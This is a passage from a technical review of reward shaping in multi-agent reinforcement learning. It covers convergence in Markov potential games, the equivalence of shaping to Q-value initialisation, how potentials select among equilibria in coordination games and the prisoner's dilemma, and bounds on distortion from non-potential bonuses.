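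Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) show in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* that agents that independently follow their own policy gradients are in effect climbing Ψ together, so with small enough steps they cannot cycle. Their bound on the number of steps needed to reach a joint policy from which no agent can gain more than ε grows as 1/ε² with exact gradients and as 1/ε⁶ with gradients estimated from sampled episodes. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, removed the explicit dependence on the number of states from the exact-gradient bound and reduced the sampled-gradient bound to 1/ε⁵.

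A variant called the natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that the final policies under this method converge to an equilibrium. In two experimental settings, they converged sooner than with the ordinary gradient. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (2023) gives a faster convergence rate for games whose stationary points are isolated and in which every state keeps a minimum chance of being visited.

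Climbing Ψ may still lead to a poor equilibrium. In the coordination table, if both agents start by playing A less than a third of the time, both gradients point towards B, and the agents end with 2 each instead of 4. It is also hard to tell from the payoffs alone whether a game belongs to the class. Leonardos and colleagues construct games that look like potential games in every state but are not Markov potential games, because actions also affect which state comes next. Other games are Markov potential games even though some of their states are zero-sum.

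*Decentralized Q-Learning* (2015) covers a broader class, the weakly acyclic games, in which agents can reach an equilibrium from any joint policy by switching to best responses one at a time in some order. Its agents see only the state and their own costs, and they reach an equilibrium with probability 1. Ding and colleagues found a family of policy-gradient methods that converges in both zero-sum and cooperative games, without the players knowing which kind they are in. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for another rule, with a remaining error proportional to the agents' exploration rate.

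Outside such classes, nobody knows an efficient way to compute even an approximate equilibrium for games with many players. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, Ma (2026) studies games in which each player's reward is the sum of its rewards from pairwise interactions with its neighbours, and all the players' rewards add up to zero. When the game has a fixed number of moves, Ma's method comes within ε of an equilibrium after about 1/ε iterations, if the players know the rules and see each other's policies. When the game has no fixed end, finding an equilibrium in policies that do not change over time is PPAD-hard, which means that an efficient method would also give efficient solutions to a large family of problems for which none is known.

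Shaping cannot remove this obstacle. The shaped game has the same equilibria as the original, so if an easily computed potential made every such game easy to solve, applying it and solving the shaped game would be an efficient way to solve the original.

### Policy gradients that circle an equilibrium

Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict with one state, but Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, also found cycles in a standard model from control engineering. In this model, several agents push on a shared system, such as a set of coupled vehicles, whose state responds linearly to their pushes. Each agent pushes in proportion to the current state and receives a penalty that rises with the square of the state and of its own push. With a single agent, policy gradients converge to the best solution.

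In these games, the agents' gradients are all zero only at an equilibrium, but this does not guarantee that the agents converge to one. An equilibrium can be a saddle of the learning process (unrelated to the saddle points of Nash-Q), where the joint updates pull the policies in along some directions and push them away along others. Agents that start at random near such an equilibrium leave it with probability 1.

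Mazumdar and colleagues sampled 1,000 two-player games at each of many parameter settings and checked whether the equilibrium they computed for each game was a saddle. The share of games where it was ranged from zero to about 25 per cent, and it was zero throughout one range of settings. The 25 per cent figure is the maximum for one family of small games, so it cannot be used as an estimate for games in general.

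They then trained agents in two of the problem games, starting close to the equilibrium with a step size of 0.05. In both games, the agents moved away from the equilibrium and settled into a repeating cycle. In one of them, a small deviation grows by at most about 1 per cent per step. A smaller step size slows this growth but does not stop it. Averaging the policies over the cycle did not produce an equilibrium either. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games* that a strong enough penalty for departing from a guiding policy can stabilise learning in games of this type, though it introduces some bias.

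### What shaping leaves unchanged

Potential-based shaping changes agent i's value in state s to Vᵢ(s) − Φᵢ(s), whatever the agents' policies. The definition of a Markov potential game uses only differences between an agent's values under two policies, so Φᵢ(s) cancels. The game therefore remains a Markov potential game with the same potential function Ψ, even if every agent has its own Φᵢ. Weakly acyclic games also remain weakly acyclic, because shaping does not change best responses. In a zero-sum game, the rewards still sum to zero at every step if the second player's shaping potential is the negative of the first player's.

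However, shaping can worsen the guaranteed speed. Zhang's bound assumes rewards between 0 and 1. If shaping doubles the range of the rewards, one has to halve them before applying the bound, and the guaranteed gap is then twice as large in the original units. Getting back to the original guarantee takes 16 times as many steps. The bound describes the worst case, and actual learning may well be faster with the same potential.

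Potential-based shaping does not change exact policy gradients. It subtracts Φᵢ(s₀) from agent i's expected return, and the agents' policies do not affect Φᵢ(s₀), so its gradient is zero. Suppose an agent in the middle cell of the corridor goes down with probability p and up otherwise, and then takes the shortest way out. Its expected return is 0.729 + 0.171p without shaping and −0.271 + 0.171p with the potential used earlier, so the slope with respect to p is 0.171 in both cases.

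If gradients were exact, two groups of agents with the same starting policies and step sizes, one trained with shaping and one without, would pass through the same joint policies, so shaping could not get them out of a cycle or lead them to a better equilibrium. The same holds in the games that Mazumdar and colleagues study for any continuous potential that is zero at the system's resting point, as long as the agents' policies bring the system to rest.

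Any effect of shaping on gradient learners must therefore come from inexactness in real learning, such as sampling error. A common gradient estimate multiplies a sampled episode's return by a factor that depends on the action taken. If the corridor agent chooses between up and down with equal probability, controlled by a single logistic parameter, this factor is 0.5 for down and −0.5 for up.

| Potential of the middle cell | Estimate after going down | Estimate after going up | Average |
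|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 0.450 | −0.3645 | 0.04275 |
| 0.8145 (the agent's current value) | 0.04275 | 0.04275 | 0.04275 |
| −10 | 5.450 | −5.3645 | 0.04275 |

The average equals the true gradient in every row. The agent can find it from a single episode with the well-chosen potential, but with the poor one it needs a great many episodes to detect a difference of 0.04 among fluctuations of more than 5. A potential does the same job as a baseline, a number that depends only on the state and is commonly subtracted in policy-gradient methods to reduce noise. With several agents, part of the noise comes from the others' choices, and a potential that depends only on the state cannot remove that part.

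Shaping also affects early value estimates, and through them exploration. Suppose a Q-learner's table starts at zero, γ is 0.9, and a step towards the goal raises the potential from 1 to 1.05. The shaping reward is 0.9 × 1.05 − 1 = −0.055. The agent then values the correct move below moves it has never tried, so it tries those instead. If the designer lowers the potential of every non-terminal state by 1, the same step earns 0.045 and the agent tends to repeat it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this interaction between the potential, the starting Q-values and the task's own rewards, and adjusts the potential without changing how it ranks the states.

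### The ideal potential

For a single agent, the most helpful potential is the optimal value function V\*. In the corridor, V\* is 1 in the bottom cell, 0.9 in the middle and 0.81 at the top. From the middle cell, moving down earns a shaped reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and moving up earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. In every state, the best action earns 0 on average and every worse action earns less, so an agent that looks only one step ahead behaves optimally.

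A designer who knew V\* would already have solved the task, so *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats a potential built from the true values as a model of good step-by-step feedback. It claims no optimality guarantee for its own approximation.

With several agents, the value of a state depends on which equilibrium they will play. Suppose agent 1 can stay out, which gives both agents 3, or enter a room where both play the coordination table with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0. With γ = 0.9, entering is worth 3.6 if both play A in the room but only 1.8 if both play B. "Enter, then play A" and "stay out, but play B if in the room" are both equilibria, each with its own value function. The table gives agent 1's shaped rewards for its first move with each value function as its potential.

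| Values used as the potential | Enter | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Both play A in the room (start 3.6, room 4) | 0 | −0.6 |
| Both play B in the room (start 3, room 2) | −1.2 | 0 |

Both potentials preserve all the equilibria, but one encourages agent 1 to enter and the other discourages it. Designing an "ideal" potential for this game therefore requires choosing an equilibrium first. Leonardos and colleagues note that different equilibria of a Markov potential game may give an agent different values, so the same choice arises throughout that class. It does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, because their equilibria all share one value function.

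The ideal potential also helps a group less than it helps a single agent. It reduces a long task to a one-state game in each state, but the agents still have to solve those games. Once both agents are in the room, the potential cannot help them choose between A and B. If the one-state game were matching pennies, the strategies of agents that followed their gradients would still cycle without converging.

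### From the shaped game back to the original

*Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2021) analysed SAM, a complete learning method with shaping. Each agent has an actor, which is its policy, and a critic, whose value estimates set the direction of the actor's updates. SAM uses centralised training with decentralised execution, so only the critics receive information about all agents.

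SAM's potentials can depend on the agents' actions as well as on the state. This lets a designer favour particular actions, but it also means that shaping lowers the Q-values in a state by different amounts for different actions and could change which action looks best. In the version that compares the current potential with the next one, Xiao and colleagues correct for this by adding the current potential back when they update the actor.

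The convergence analysis first holds the policies fixed and shows that the critics converge in the shaped game. It then shows that the actors also converge, because they learn much more slowly than the critics. At the resulting joint policy, each agent's gradient in the original game is no larger than the critic's remaining error multiplied by a measure of how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. If these are 0.05 and 2, the gradient is at most 0.1, and if the critic has no error, the gradient is zero.

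The result thus preserves near-stationarity, meaning that no agent can improve much by changing its parameters slightly. This is weaker than being near an equilibrium. In the coordination table, suppose agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B, each with probability 0.999, and both policies are parameterized on the logistic scale. Their gradients are only about 0.002 and 0.004, yet they could gain about 2 and 4 by switching actions. Leonardos and colleagues can equate near-stationary points with near-equilibria because their agents adjust action probabilities directly and the game has a common Ψ.

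The analysis assumes that each agent knows the others' actions, that rewards are bounded, and that the agents' policies keep the system moving through all its states. It also assumes linear critics, which estimate values as weighted sums of fixed features. A potential can therefore tighten or loosen the bound, depending on whether those features fit Vᵢ − Φᵢ better or worse than they fit Vᵢ.

Matching pennies meets all the assumptions that Xiao and colleagues state, yet idealised gradient learning circles its equilibrium forever. Their theorem is therefore best read as applying only to games in which the actors' learning settles, a condition they do not list.

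In the experiments, Xiao and colleagues used deep networks and an existing method called MADDPG, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. They tested three tasks in which agents move about a plane and receive a reward only on reaching or touching something:

- In cooperative navigation, the agents must spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding.
- In physical deception, they must cover the landmarks so that an adversary cannot tell which one is the target.
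- In predator-prey, a group must catch a faster prey.

Agents with shaping scored well above agents with only the sparse reward in all three tasks. In cooperative navigation, the unshaped agents did not learn to cover even some of the landmarks. The potentials that also favoured particular actions gave the highest average scores over the last 1,000 training episodes. Another method, which spreads each episode's total reward evenly over its steps, scored lowest in every task.

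For the two landmark tasks, the designers assigned each agent its own landmark and based the potential on the agents' distances to their assigned landmarks. With three agents and three landmarks, there are six possible assignments, and the potential favours one. Favouring one assignment is a choice among equilibria, which an ideal potential also makes. Xiao and colleagues report that without such an assignment, agents may be drawn to different landmarks at different times. The experiment does not separate the benefit of frequent feedback from the benefit of assigning landmarks in advance.

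The shaped agents' rewards also fluctuated much less in the physical deception task, where competing policies often keep changing in response to each other. Since potential-based shaping leaves exact gradients unchanged, the smaller fluctuations probably came from better gradient estimates or from reaching a different region of joint policies, not from a change in the underlying learning dynamics.

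### How many samples shaping can save

As Bahrpeyma stresses, invariance theorems show that shaping is safe but do not show that it helps. Most research on its benefits has studied single agents. In 2003, Laud and DeJong related learning time to the reward horizon, the number of steps an agent must look ahead to choose well. The ideal potential reduces this number to one. In 2022, Gupta and colleagues showed that a shaping function close to the optimal values can let an agent skip large parts of the state space.

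*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives an example that makes the gains easy to compare. The task's size depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂. The agent can learn a shaping reward from its own successes, receive a bonus for exploring, or do both. The last column gives the formulas' values for n₁ = n₂ = 20.

| Help | Samples needed | With n₁ = n₂ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | at least 2^n₁ − 1 on average | 1,048,575 |
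| Learned shaping only | at least 2^(n₁ − 1) on average | 524,288 |
| Exploration bonus only | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 840 |
| Both | at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | 42 |

Learned shaping lets the learner identify the best action by looking one step ahead, but only after the first success, and finding that success by chance takes most of the time. The exploration bonus brings the first success quickly but spreads the information slowly. A potential supplied by the designer at the start can help with both if it steers the learner in the right direction. These figures are for one constructed task and one simplified learner, and the shaping in that task is not potential-based, so the pattern is more informative than the exact numbers.

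Random play succeeds much less often when several agents must succeed together. If one agent has to choose correctly between two options 20 times, random play succeeds about once in a million episodes. If two agents must both do so in the same episode, it succeeds about once in a trillion. Guidance before the first success should therefore help a group more than a single agent, but this is inferred from the odds of random success and not proved for multi-agent learning. Xiao and colleagues left the sample efficiency of SAM to future work.

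## Same equilibria, different outcome: how shaping selects among them

Potential-based shaping leaves a game's equilibria unchanged but can change which one the agents reach, because it alters what they try early in training. For agents that keep a table of Q-values, shaping has exactly the same effect as changing the starting values.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts with a table of, for example, all zeros. The other receives only the original reward and starts with the same table, but with the potential of the state, Φ(s), added to each entry. If both go through the same states, actions and original rewards, every update changes the two tables by the same amount.

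The three-cell corridor shows why. As before, the potential is 2 in the bottom cell and 1 in the middle cell, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. When the shaped learner first steps from the middle cell to the bottom one, it receives 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and its entry for that move rises from 0 to 0.4. The unshaped learner receives no reward for the move, but its entry starts at 1 and it already values the next state at 2. The bracketed term in its update is also 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so its entry rises from 1 to 1.4. On the step from the bottom cell into the rewarded exit, the shaped learner's entry falls from 0 to −0.5 and the unshaped learner's falls from 2 to 1.5.

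However long the two learners train, their Q-values for every action in state s differ by Φ(s). This does not affect behaviour if the agent chooses actions based only on the differences between Q-values in a state. The greedy, ε-greedy and soft-max rules all do this, the last by making an action exponentially more likely as its value rises. A rule that chose actions in proportion to their values would break the equivalence. With values of 1 and 3, it would choose the first action 25 per cent of the time, but adding 10 to both values would raise this to 46 per cent.

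Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to games by including every agent's action and reward in the sequence of experience, so that the argument holds for each agent separately. The other agents face the same behaviour whether the designer shapes an agent's reward or raises its starting values. The group therefore has the same chance in both cases of ending at a given joint policy, or of never settling.

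*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence "unrealistically strict". They include a fixed potential and identical experience. With a neural network, the equivalence is only a guide to what shaping does, because a designer can't set each starting value separately and one update changes the values of many states. A potential can be any function of the state, so it is often more practical there.

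The overall level of the potential matters as well as its shape. Wiewiora notes that an agent whose Q-values start below their true level may take time exponential in the size of the task to find a goal. In a deterministic environment, Q-values that start too high keep this time polynomial, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it moves on to untried ones.

Even with the ideal potential V\*, the effect of shaping depends on the agent's initial action values. V\* gives every best action a shaped reward of 0, so if the values start at 0, a best action that the agent has tried still ties with actions it hasn't. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recommends starting the values slightly below 0, so that the first trial of a best action raises its value above the others. Such a tie slows learning for a single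 agent, but in a game it can affect the outcome.

### Why games remember where learning began

Under the usual conditions, a single Q-learner eventually corrects its starting values, but a group may never do so because each agent's early behaviour affects the others' estimates.

Suppose two agents play the coordination table with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, each round is a complete episode, and α = 0.5. All entries start at 0, and both agents happen to play B first. Each agent's entry for B rises to 1 while its entry for A stays at 0, so both keep playing B. An agent that tries A alone earns 0, so its entry for A remains at 0.

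Giving the state a potential of 5 is equivalent to starting every entry at 5. If both agents again play B first, the payoff of 2 lowers the entry for B to 3.5, and both switch to A. The payoff of 4 then lowers the entry for A to 4.5, and further rounds bring it closer to 4 but never below it. Both agents therefore stay with A, apart from occasional exploration. The potential made them switch by starting the entries above B's payoff, although it contained no information about which action was better.

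*Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning* (Wellman and Hu, 1998) found a similar dependence in a simulated market where one agent built a model of how the others would respond to it. The market reliably reached a conjectural equilibrium, in which each agent's observations are consistent with its expectations. Which equilibrium it reached depended heavily on the modelling agent's initial belief, because that agent's actions tended to make its expectations come true. Depending on the initial belief, the agent could end up better or worse off than if it had not modelled the others. Devlin and Kudenko use this result to argue that shaping must matter in games, because shaping is equivalent to setting initial beliefs.

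More accurate beliefs don't necessarily lead to a better equilibrium. In *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003) tested agents that hold probabilistic beliefs about the rewards and their partner's behaviour. In one game, two equilibria were worth 10 and a third was worth 2, but agents that aimed for different high-value equilibria lost 100. With good prior information about the rewards, pairs of one type of agent settled on the equilibrium worth 2 in 22 of 30 runs, and pairs of another type did so in 23 of 30. They still collected more discounted reward than pairs without that information, because they avoided heavily penalised mistakes while learning.

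### The coordination game

Devlin and Kudenko's coordination game has two actions (a and b) and six states. In the starting state s₁, agent 1's action a leads to the risky state s₂ and action b to the safe state s₃. From s₂, matching actions lead to s₄ (a reward of 10) and different ones to s₅ (−10). From s₃, any choice leads to s₆ (a reward of 9). A third move returns the pair to s₁, whatever they choose. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier used a version with a safe reward of 6 that never ends, so a pair that learns to match collects 10 repeatedly. Devlin and Kudenko divided their game into episodes of three moves.

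They trained four groups of Q-learners with a discount factor of 1:

- The first group received no shaping.
- The second received a "good" potential of 5 in s₁, 10 in s₂, 15 in s₄ and 0 elsewhere.
- The third received a "bad" potential, which had the 15 in the mismatch state s₅ instead of s₄.
- The fourth received flat bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 for entering s₁, s₂ and s₅, which are not potential-based.

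Each cell below adds up the rewards for the three moves of a route, including both the original reward and any shaping.

| Route | No shaping | Good potential | Bad potential | Flat bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, same action | 0 + 10 + 0 = 10 | 5 + 15 − 10 = 10 | 5 + 0 + 5 = 10 | 10 + 10 + 5 = 25 |
| Risky, different actions | 0 − 10 + 0 = −10 | 5 − 20 + 5 = −10 | 5 − 5 − 10 = −10 | 10 + 20 + 5 = 35 |
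| Safe | 0 + 9 + 0 = 9 | −5 + 9 + 5 = 9 | −5 + 9 + 5 = 9 | 0 + 9 + 5 = 14 |

Both potentials leave the totals unchanged, as the invariance proof requires, but the learning results differed greatly. Devlin and Kudenko ran each experiment 100 times for 100,000 episodes and measured how often the agents followed each route in the most recent 100 episodes. The agents ended on the best route 72 per cent of the time without shaping, 100 per cent with the good potential and 0 per cent with the bad one, which led them to the safe branch. Agents with the bad potential did not learn to choose different actions, despite the bonus for reaching s₅.

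After 2,000 episodes, agents with the good potential were already more likely to follow the best route than agents without shaping ever were. Agents with the bad potential also learned faster than unshaped agents, settling after about 10,000 episodes rather than 29,000. A learning curve that flattens early is therefore not evidence that the agents have found a good equilibrium.

Devlin and Kudenko attribute the different outcomes to exploration, but they do not trace individual updates. The order of the rewards in the table suggests how this could work. With the good potential, matching actions brings 15 immediately, while the −10 on the third move affects earlier choices only after further visits. Until then, the risky route appears to be worth 20 if the agents match, and the safe route 4. That gives both agents time to settle on the same action.

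With the bad potential, matching yields 0. If the table starts at zero, untried actions also have value 0, so a successful match gives neither agent a reason to repeat its choice. Until the third move has an effect, the risky route appears to be worth at most 5, compared with 4 for the safe one. A few mismatches are enough to make agent 1 switch to the safe branch, and once it stops visiting s₂, the agents get little practice at matching there.

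The true margin between the two routes is also only 1, so exploration alone can reverse it. Suppose agent 2 has settled on action a in s₂ but still takes a random action with probability ε. It then plays b with probability ε/2, and matching earns agent 1 an average of 10 − 10ε. At ε = 0.1, this equals the safe reward of 9. Devlin and Kudenko report neither the exploration rate nor the learning rate for this experiment, so it is hard to tell how much the 72 per cent depends on them.

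By the same arithmetic, the safe branch is an equilibrium only if agent 2 would play each action at least 5 per cent of the time in s₂. If agent 2 were certain to play a there, agent 1 could enter s₂, play a as well and earn 10 instead of 9. Under the definition that requires best responses in every state, both agents must play a and b equally often in s₂, which would earn them 0 on average. Whether the pairs on the safe branch had reached an exact equilibrium therefore depends on what agent 2 would have done in s₂, which they had stopped visiting.

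The flat bonuses changed the game itself. Choosing different actions now brings 35, so either agent gains 10 by switching away from a match. Agent 1 also does better by entering s₂ than by staying safe, whatever agent 2 does there. This is why the fourth group learned to choose different actions. The bonus for returning to s₁ is the same on every route, so it does not affect how the outcomes rank. With the other bonuses unchanged, any bonus above 20 for entering s₅ would have made a mismatch the most rewarding outcome.

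### The same potentials in a second experiment

Two years later, Devlin repeated the game with a safe reward of 5 and the same good and bad potentials, in 100 runs of 500 episodes each. The learning rate was 0.5, the discount factor was 0.99, and the exploration rate started at 0.3 and fell by 1 per cent per episode. Agents without shaping learned the best route less than 10 per cent of the time. The good potential raised that share considerably, but agents with the bad potential did better on average than those with the good one. Another potential, which rose along the safe branch, always led the agents to take that branch.

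Devlin explains the surprising result by noting that the bad potential rewards agents for entering s₂, where they may then discover the benefit of matching. This explains why the bad potential did better than no shaping, but not why it beat the good one, because both give the same reward for entering s₂.

The penalty for early mistakes may explain the rest. A first mismatch brings −20 with the good potential but only about −5 with the bad one. At a learning rate of 0.5, two mismatches in a row with the good potential can make the risky route look worse than the safe one, while a pair of agents with the bad potential can keep trying the risky route. The lower safe reward under the bad potential also leaves more room for error, because it increases the risky route's early lead from 1 to about 5.

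The two experiments used the same potentials in nearly the same game, but the potentials ranked in opposite orders. A potential called "good" because it points towards the best equilibrium may therefore not help agents learn to reach it. The result also depends on the rewards, the learning rate and the amount of exploration.

### One shaped agent can lead another

A designer may control only one of the agents. In *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) studied this case in a repeated game. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player 0. Each agent remembers what both players did in the previous round, so the potential can have a different value in each of four states.

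To find a potential, Babes and colleagues checked which of the 16 deterministic strategies with this memory are best responses to themselves after every possible previous round. Three qualified: always defecting; grim, which punishes defection; and Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. Pavlov earns by far the most, so they used its values for the four states as the potential.

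With γ = 0.9 and no exploration, the value after matching choices is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, because two Pavlov players then cooperate and earn 3 in every round. After different choices, the value is 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, because both defect once, earn 1 and then return to cooperation. An agent that defects during cooperation earns 4, then 1, then 3 in every later round, for a discounted total of 29.2, which is less than the 30 it would earn by continuing to cooperate. If the reward for defecting alone were 5, the total would be 30.2 and Pavlov would no longer be stable. Babes and colleagues note that cooperation would then need a strategy with a longer memory.

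They paired different agents with an ordinary Q-learner for 40,000 rounds and repeated each pairing 1,000 times. The table gives the first agent's average reward per round over the last 5,000 rounds.

| First agent, against an ordinary Q-learner | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.110 |
| Ordinary Q-learner | 1.507 | 2.781 | 2.923 |
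| Q-learner shaped with Pavlov's values | 2.253 | 2.786 | 2.811 |
| Tit for tat (copies the opponent's last move) | 2.926 | 2.930 | 2.933 |

Shaping one agent mainly made poor runs less common. It hardly changed the median and slightly lowered the upper quartile. Babes and colleagues describe the result as consistent cooperation, but the lower quartile of 2.253 is well below the mutual cooperation payoff of 3, so many runs still included substantial defection. Tit for tat was more reliable at leading the learner to cooperate. However, it earned only 3 against an opponent that always cooperates, while the shaped learner learned to defect and earned about 3.97, the same as an unshaped one. The potential thus influenced an opponent that was still learning without preventing the shaped agent from learning a best response to a fixed one.

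It is unclear how much of this influence came from Pavlov in particular. The shaped agent in effect started with values of 28 to 30, while the ordinary learner started at 0, and permanent mutual defection is worth only 10. High starting values alone would make an agent slow to accept defection. Babes and colleagues did not separate the two explanations by testing a learner whose values all started at 30. They also warn that success depends on the learning rates. The opponent in these runs learned twice as fast as the shaped agent. If the opponent learns too slowly, the shaped agent adapts to it instead of leading it.

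### Plans as potentials, and plans that conflict

In larger tasks, a designer can't list every equilibrium and choose one. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2016), therefore took their potentials from a planner, a program that finds a sequence of high-level steps such as "move from hall A to room A" and "take flag A". The potential rises with each completed step of the plan. An agent that strays from the plan keeps the potential of the last step it reached, so the shaping penalises exploration very little. All final states have a potential of 0.

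In their main task, two agents move through a grid of rooms containing six flags. When both have reached the goal, each receives 100 for every flag the pair has collected. The discount factor of 0.99 favours short routes. Each agent sees only its own position and the flags it has picked up, so it can't tell directly which flags its partner has taken.

Devlin and Kudenko compared two kinds of plan. In the joint plan, agent 1 collects flags A and B and agent 2 collects the other four. In the individual plans, each agent plans as if it were alone, so both plan to collect all six flags. They scaled every potential to the same maximum, 600, because a larger potential would have made the agents more likely to follow the plan.

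Over 30 runs, agents with either kind of plan ended up performing better than agents without shaping. Agents with the joint plan learned to divide the work efficiently and collect all the flags. With individual plans, agent 1 typically went straight to the goal and left agent 2 to collect everything. The pair still earned the full reward of 600, but later, so it was discounted more. For example, a reward of 600 is discounted to 363 after 50 steps and to 269 after 80.

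Occasionally, agent 1 collected one or two flags, always from the end of agent 2's plan and never from the beginning of its own. This suggests how a pair can get stuck with a poor division of labour. If agent 1 starts taking a flag, agent 2 may still walk to the empty spot, so the pair saves little time until agent 2 changes too. Devlin and Kudenko didn't calculate whether either agent could have gained by switching alone, so it is unclear whether the usual outcome was an equilibrium or the agents had not finished learning.

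They tried several ways of overcoming the conflict:

- **Rewarding agents separately.** Agent 1 began to collect flags, but the pair no longer collected all six. Each agent followed its plan for two or three flags and then left for the goal, because the next flag was often gone.
- **Starting every Q-value at 600.** The extra exploration often led agents with individual plans to the efficient division of labour, although learning took longer. The improvement for this group narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.064), and a significant gap to the joint plan remained.
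- **Reducing the overlap between the plans.** With low starting values, plans that had fewer flags in common improved final performance. With high starting values, they mainly shortened learning. But someone has to coordinate the plans in advance to reduce the overlap.

When Devlin and Kudenko doubled the number of flags to twelve, training with high starting values took so long that they completed only one run. Adding a third agent did not reduce the performance of agents with individual plans. The new agent started in the middle of the map, so most flags were clearly closest to one agent. Conflicting plans do less harm when the layout of the task already favours a particular division of work among the agents.

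### How many runs it takes to see selection

A small experiment can miss these effects entirely. In the 2011 coordination game, agents without shaping reached the best equilibrium about 72 per cent of the time. If the runs are independent, the probability that five runs all reach it is 0.72⁵, or about 19 per cent. An experimenter who saw only those five runs could easily conclude that the game has one outcome.

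| Number of runs without shaping | Chance that all reach the best equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.1% |

Showing that shaping made a difference takes more runs than showing that a second outcome exists. Suppose that 7 of 10 runs without shaping reach the best equilibrium, and all 10 with shaping do. If shaping had no effect, the three failures would all fall in the same group 21 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence. If 14 of 20 runs reach it without shaping and all 20 do with shaping, the chance of such a split falls to 2 per cent. Rare harm is even harder to detect. A potential that sends 5 per cent of runs to a bad equilibrium will produce no failures in 30 runs about 21 per cent of the time.

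Average scores can hide which equilibrium the agents reached, even when there are enough runs. If all the unshaped pairs that missed the best route took the safe one, their average reward was 0.72 × 10 + 0.28 × 9 = 9.72. Pairs trained with the good potential averaged 10, and those trained with the bad one averaged 9. These averages differ by at most about 10 per cent, although the share of runs on the best route ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. A fair test therefore has to report how many runs reached each equilibrium and how many reached none.

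In Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's version of the coordination game, an existing method, WoLF-PHC, reached the best policy in 17 of 30 runs with a discount factor of 0.75, but in only 1 of 30 with a discount factor of 0.99. Their own method reached it in 15 and 18 runs, respectively. Testing at only one of these discount factors would have given a misleading comparison. A fair test of shaping also needs to cover several learning rates, exploration rates and discount factors, and should include a control group with uniformly high starting values.

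The scores must also come from the original reward, without any shaping. By choosing different actions, the agents with flat bonuses earned 35 per episode during training, which was more than any other group could earn. Under the original reward, the same choices lost them 10.

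## Bonuses that change what is stable

Many bonuses designers use are not potential-based and can create new equilibria, as the flat bonuses in the coordination game did. A designer may want such a bonus because it can remove a bad equilibrium. A bonus's effect on the equilibria depends on its size, the discount factor and how much each agent would lose in the original game by changing its behaviour.

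### How much a small bonus can distort

Suppose the shaping reward always lies between −δ and δ. With discount factor γ < 1, its discounted total over an endless run is at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ) in absolute value. Shaping therefore changes an agent's value under any joint policy by at most δ/(1 − γ).

Now take an equilibrium of the shaped game and let one agent switch to another policy. Its original value after switching is at most δ/(1 − γ) above its shaped value after switching. That shaped value is no higher than the shaped value of staying, which in turn is at most δ/(1 − γ) above the original value of staying. In the original game, the agent can therefore gain at most

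2δ / (1 − γ)

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2. If the only original reward is 1 for reaching a goal, the agents can ignore the task entirely and still be within the bound. An agent might well do so, because staying on a cell that gives a bonus of 0.01 per step earns a discounted total of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, which is more than the goal is worth from two or more moves away.

The bound can't be improved in general. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between action A, with an original reward of 0 and a bonus of 0.01, and action B, with an original reward of 0.0199 and a bonus of −0.01. With the bonuses included, A yields 0.01 and B yields 0.0099, so the agent chooses A and loses 0.0199 of original reward at every step, or 1.99 in total.

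Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021), in *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games*, prove a broader result that also allows for small changes in the transition probabilities. They point out that this result limits only how much an agent could gain by switching policies. It does not show that the agents' policies are close to any equilibrium of the original game.

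If the bonus is never negative, or never positive, the bound halves to δ/(1 − γ). *IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) proves this for a single agent that receives a penalty. The result also holds in games, because an agent that changes its policy while the others keep theirs faces a single-agent problem. The paper also shows that the optimal policy remains optimal under the penalty if, in every state, the best action's value exceeds every other action's by more than this bound. In a game, an equilibrium remains an equilibrium if each agent's actions have such a margin while the other agents keep to their equilibrium policies.

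Equilibria in which agents randomise have no margin, because an agent randomises only between actions that are equally good for it. In matching pennies, suppose agent 1 receives a bonus of 0.1 for showing heads. Agent 1 is now indifferent between heads and tails only if agent 2 shows heads 47.5 per cent of the time instead of 50. In equilibrium, the bonus therefore changes agent 2's behaviour but not agent 1's, because agent 1 must still show heads half the time to keep agent 2 indifferent.

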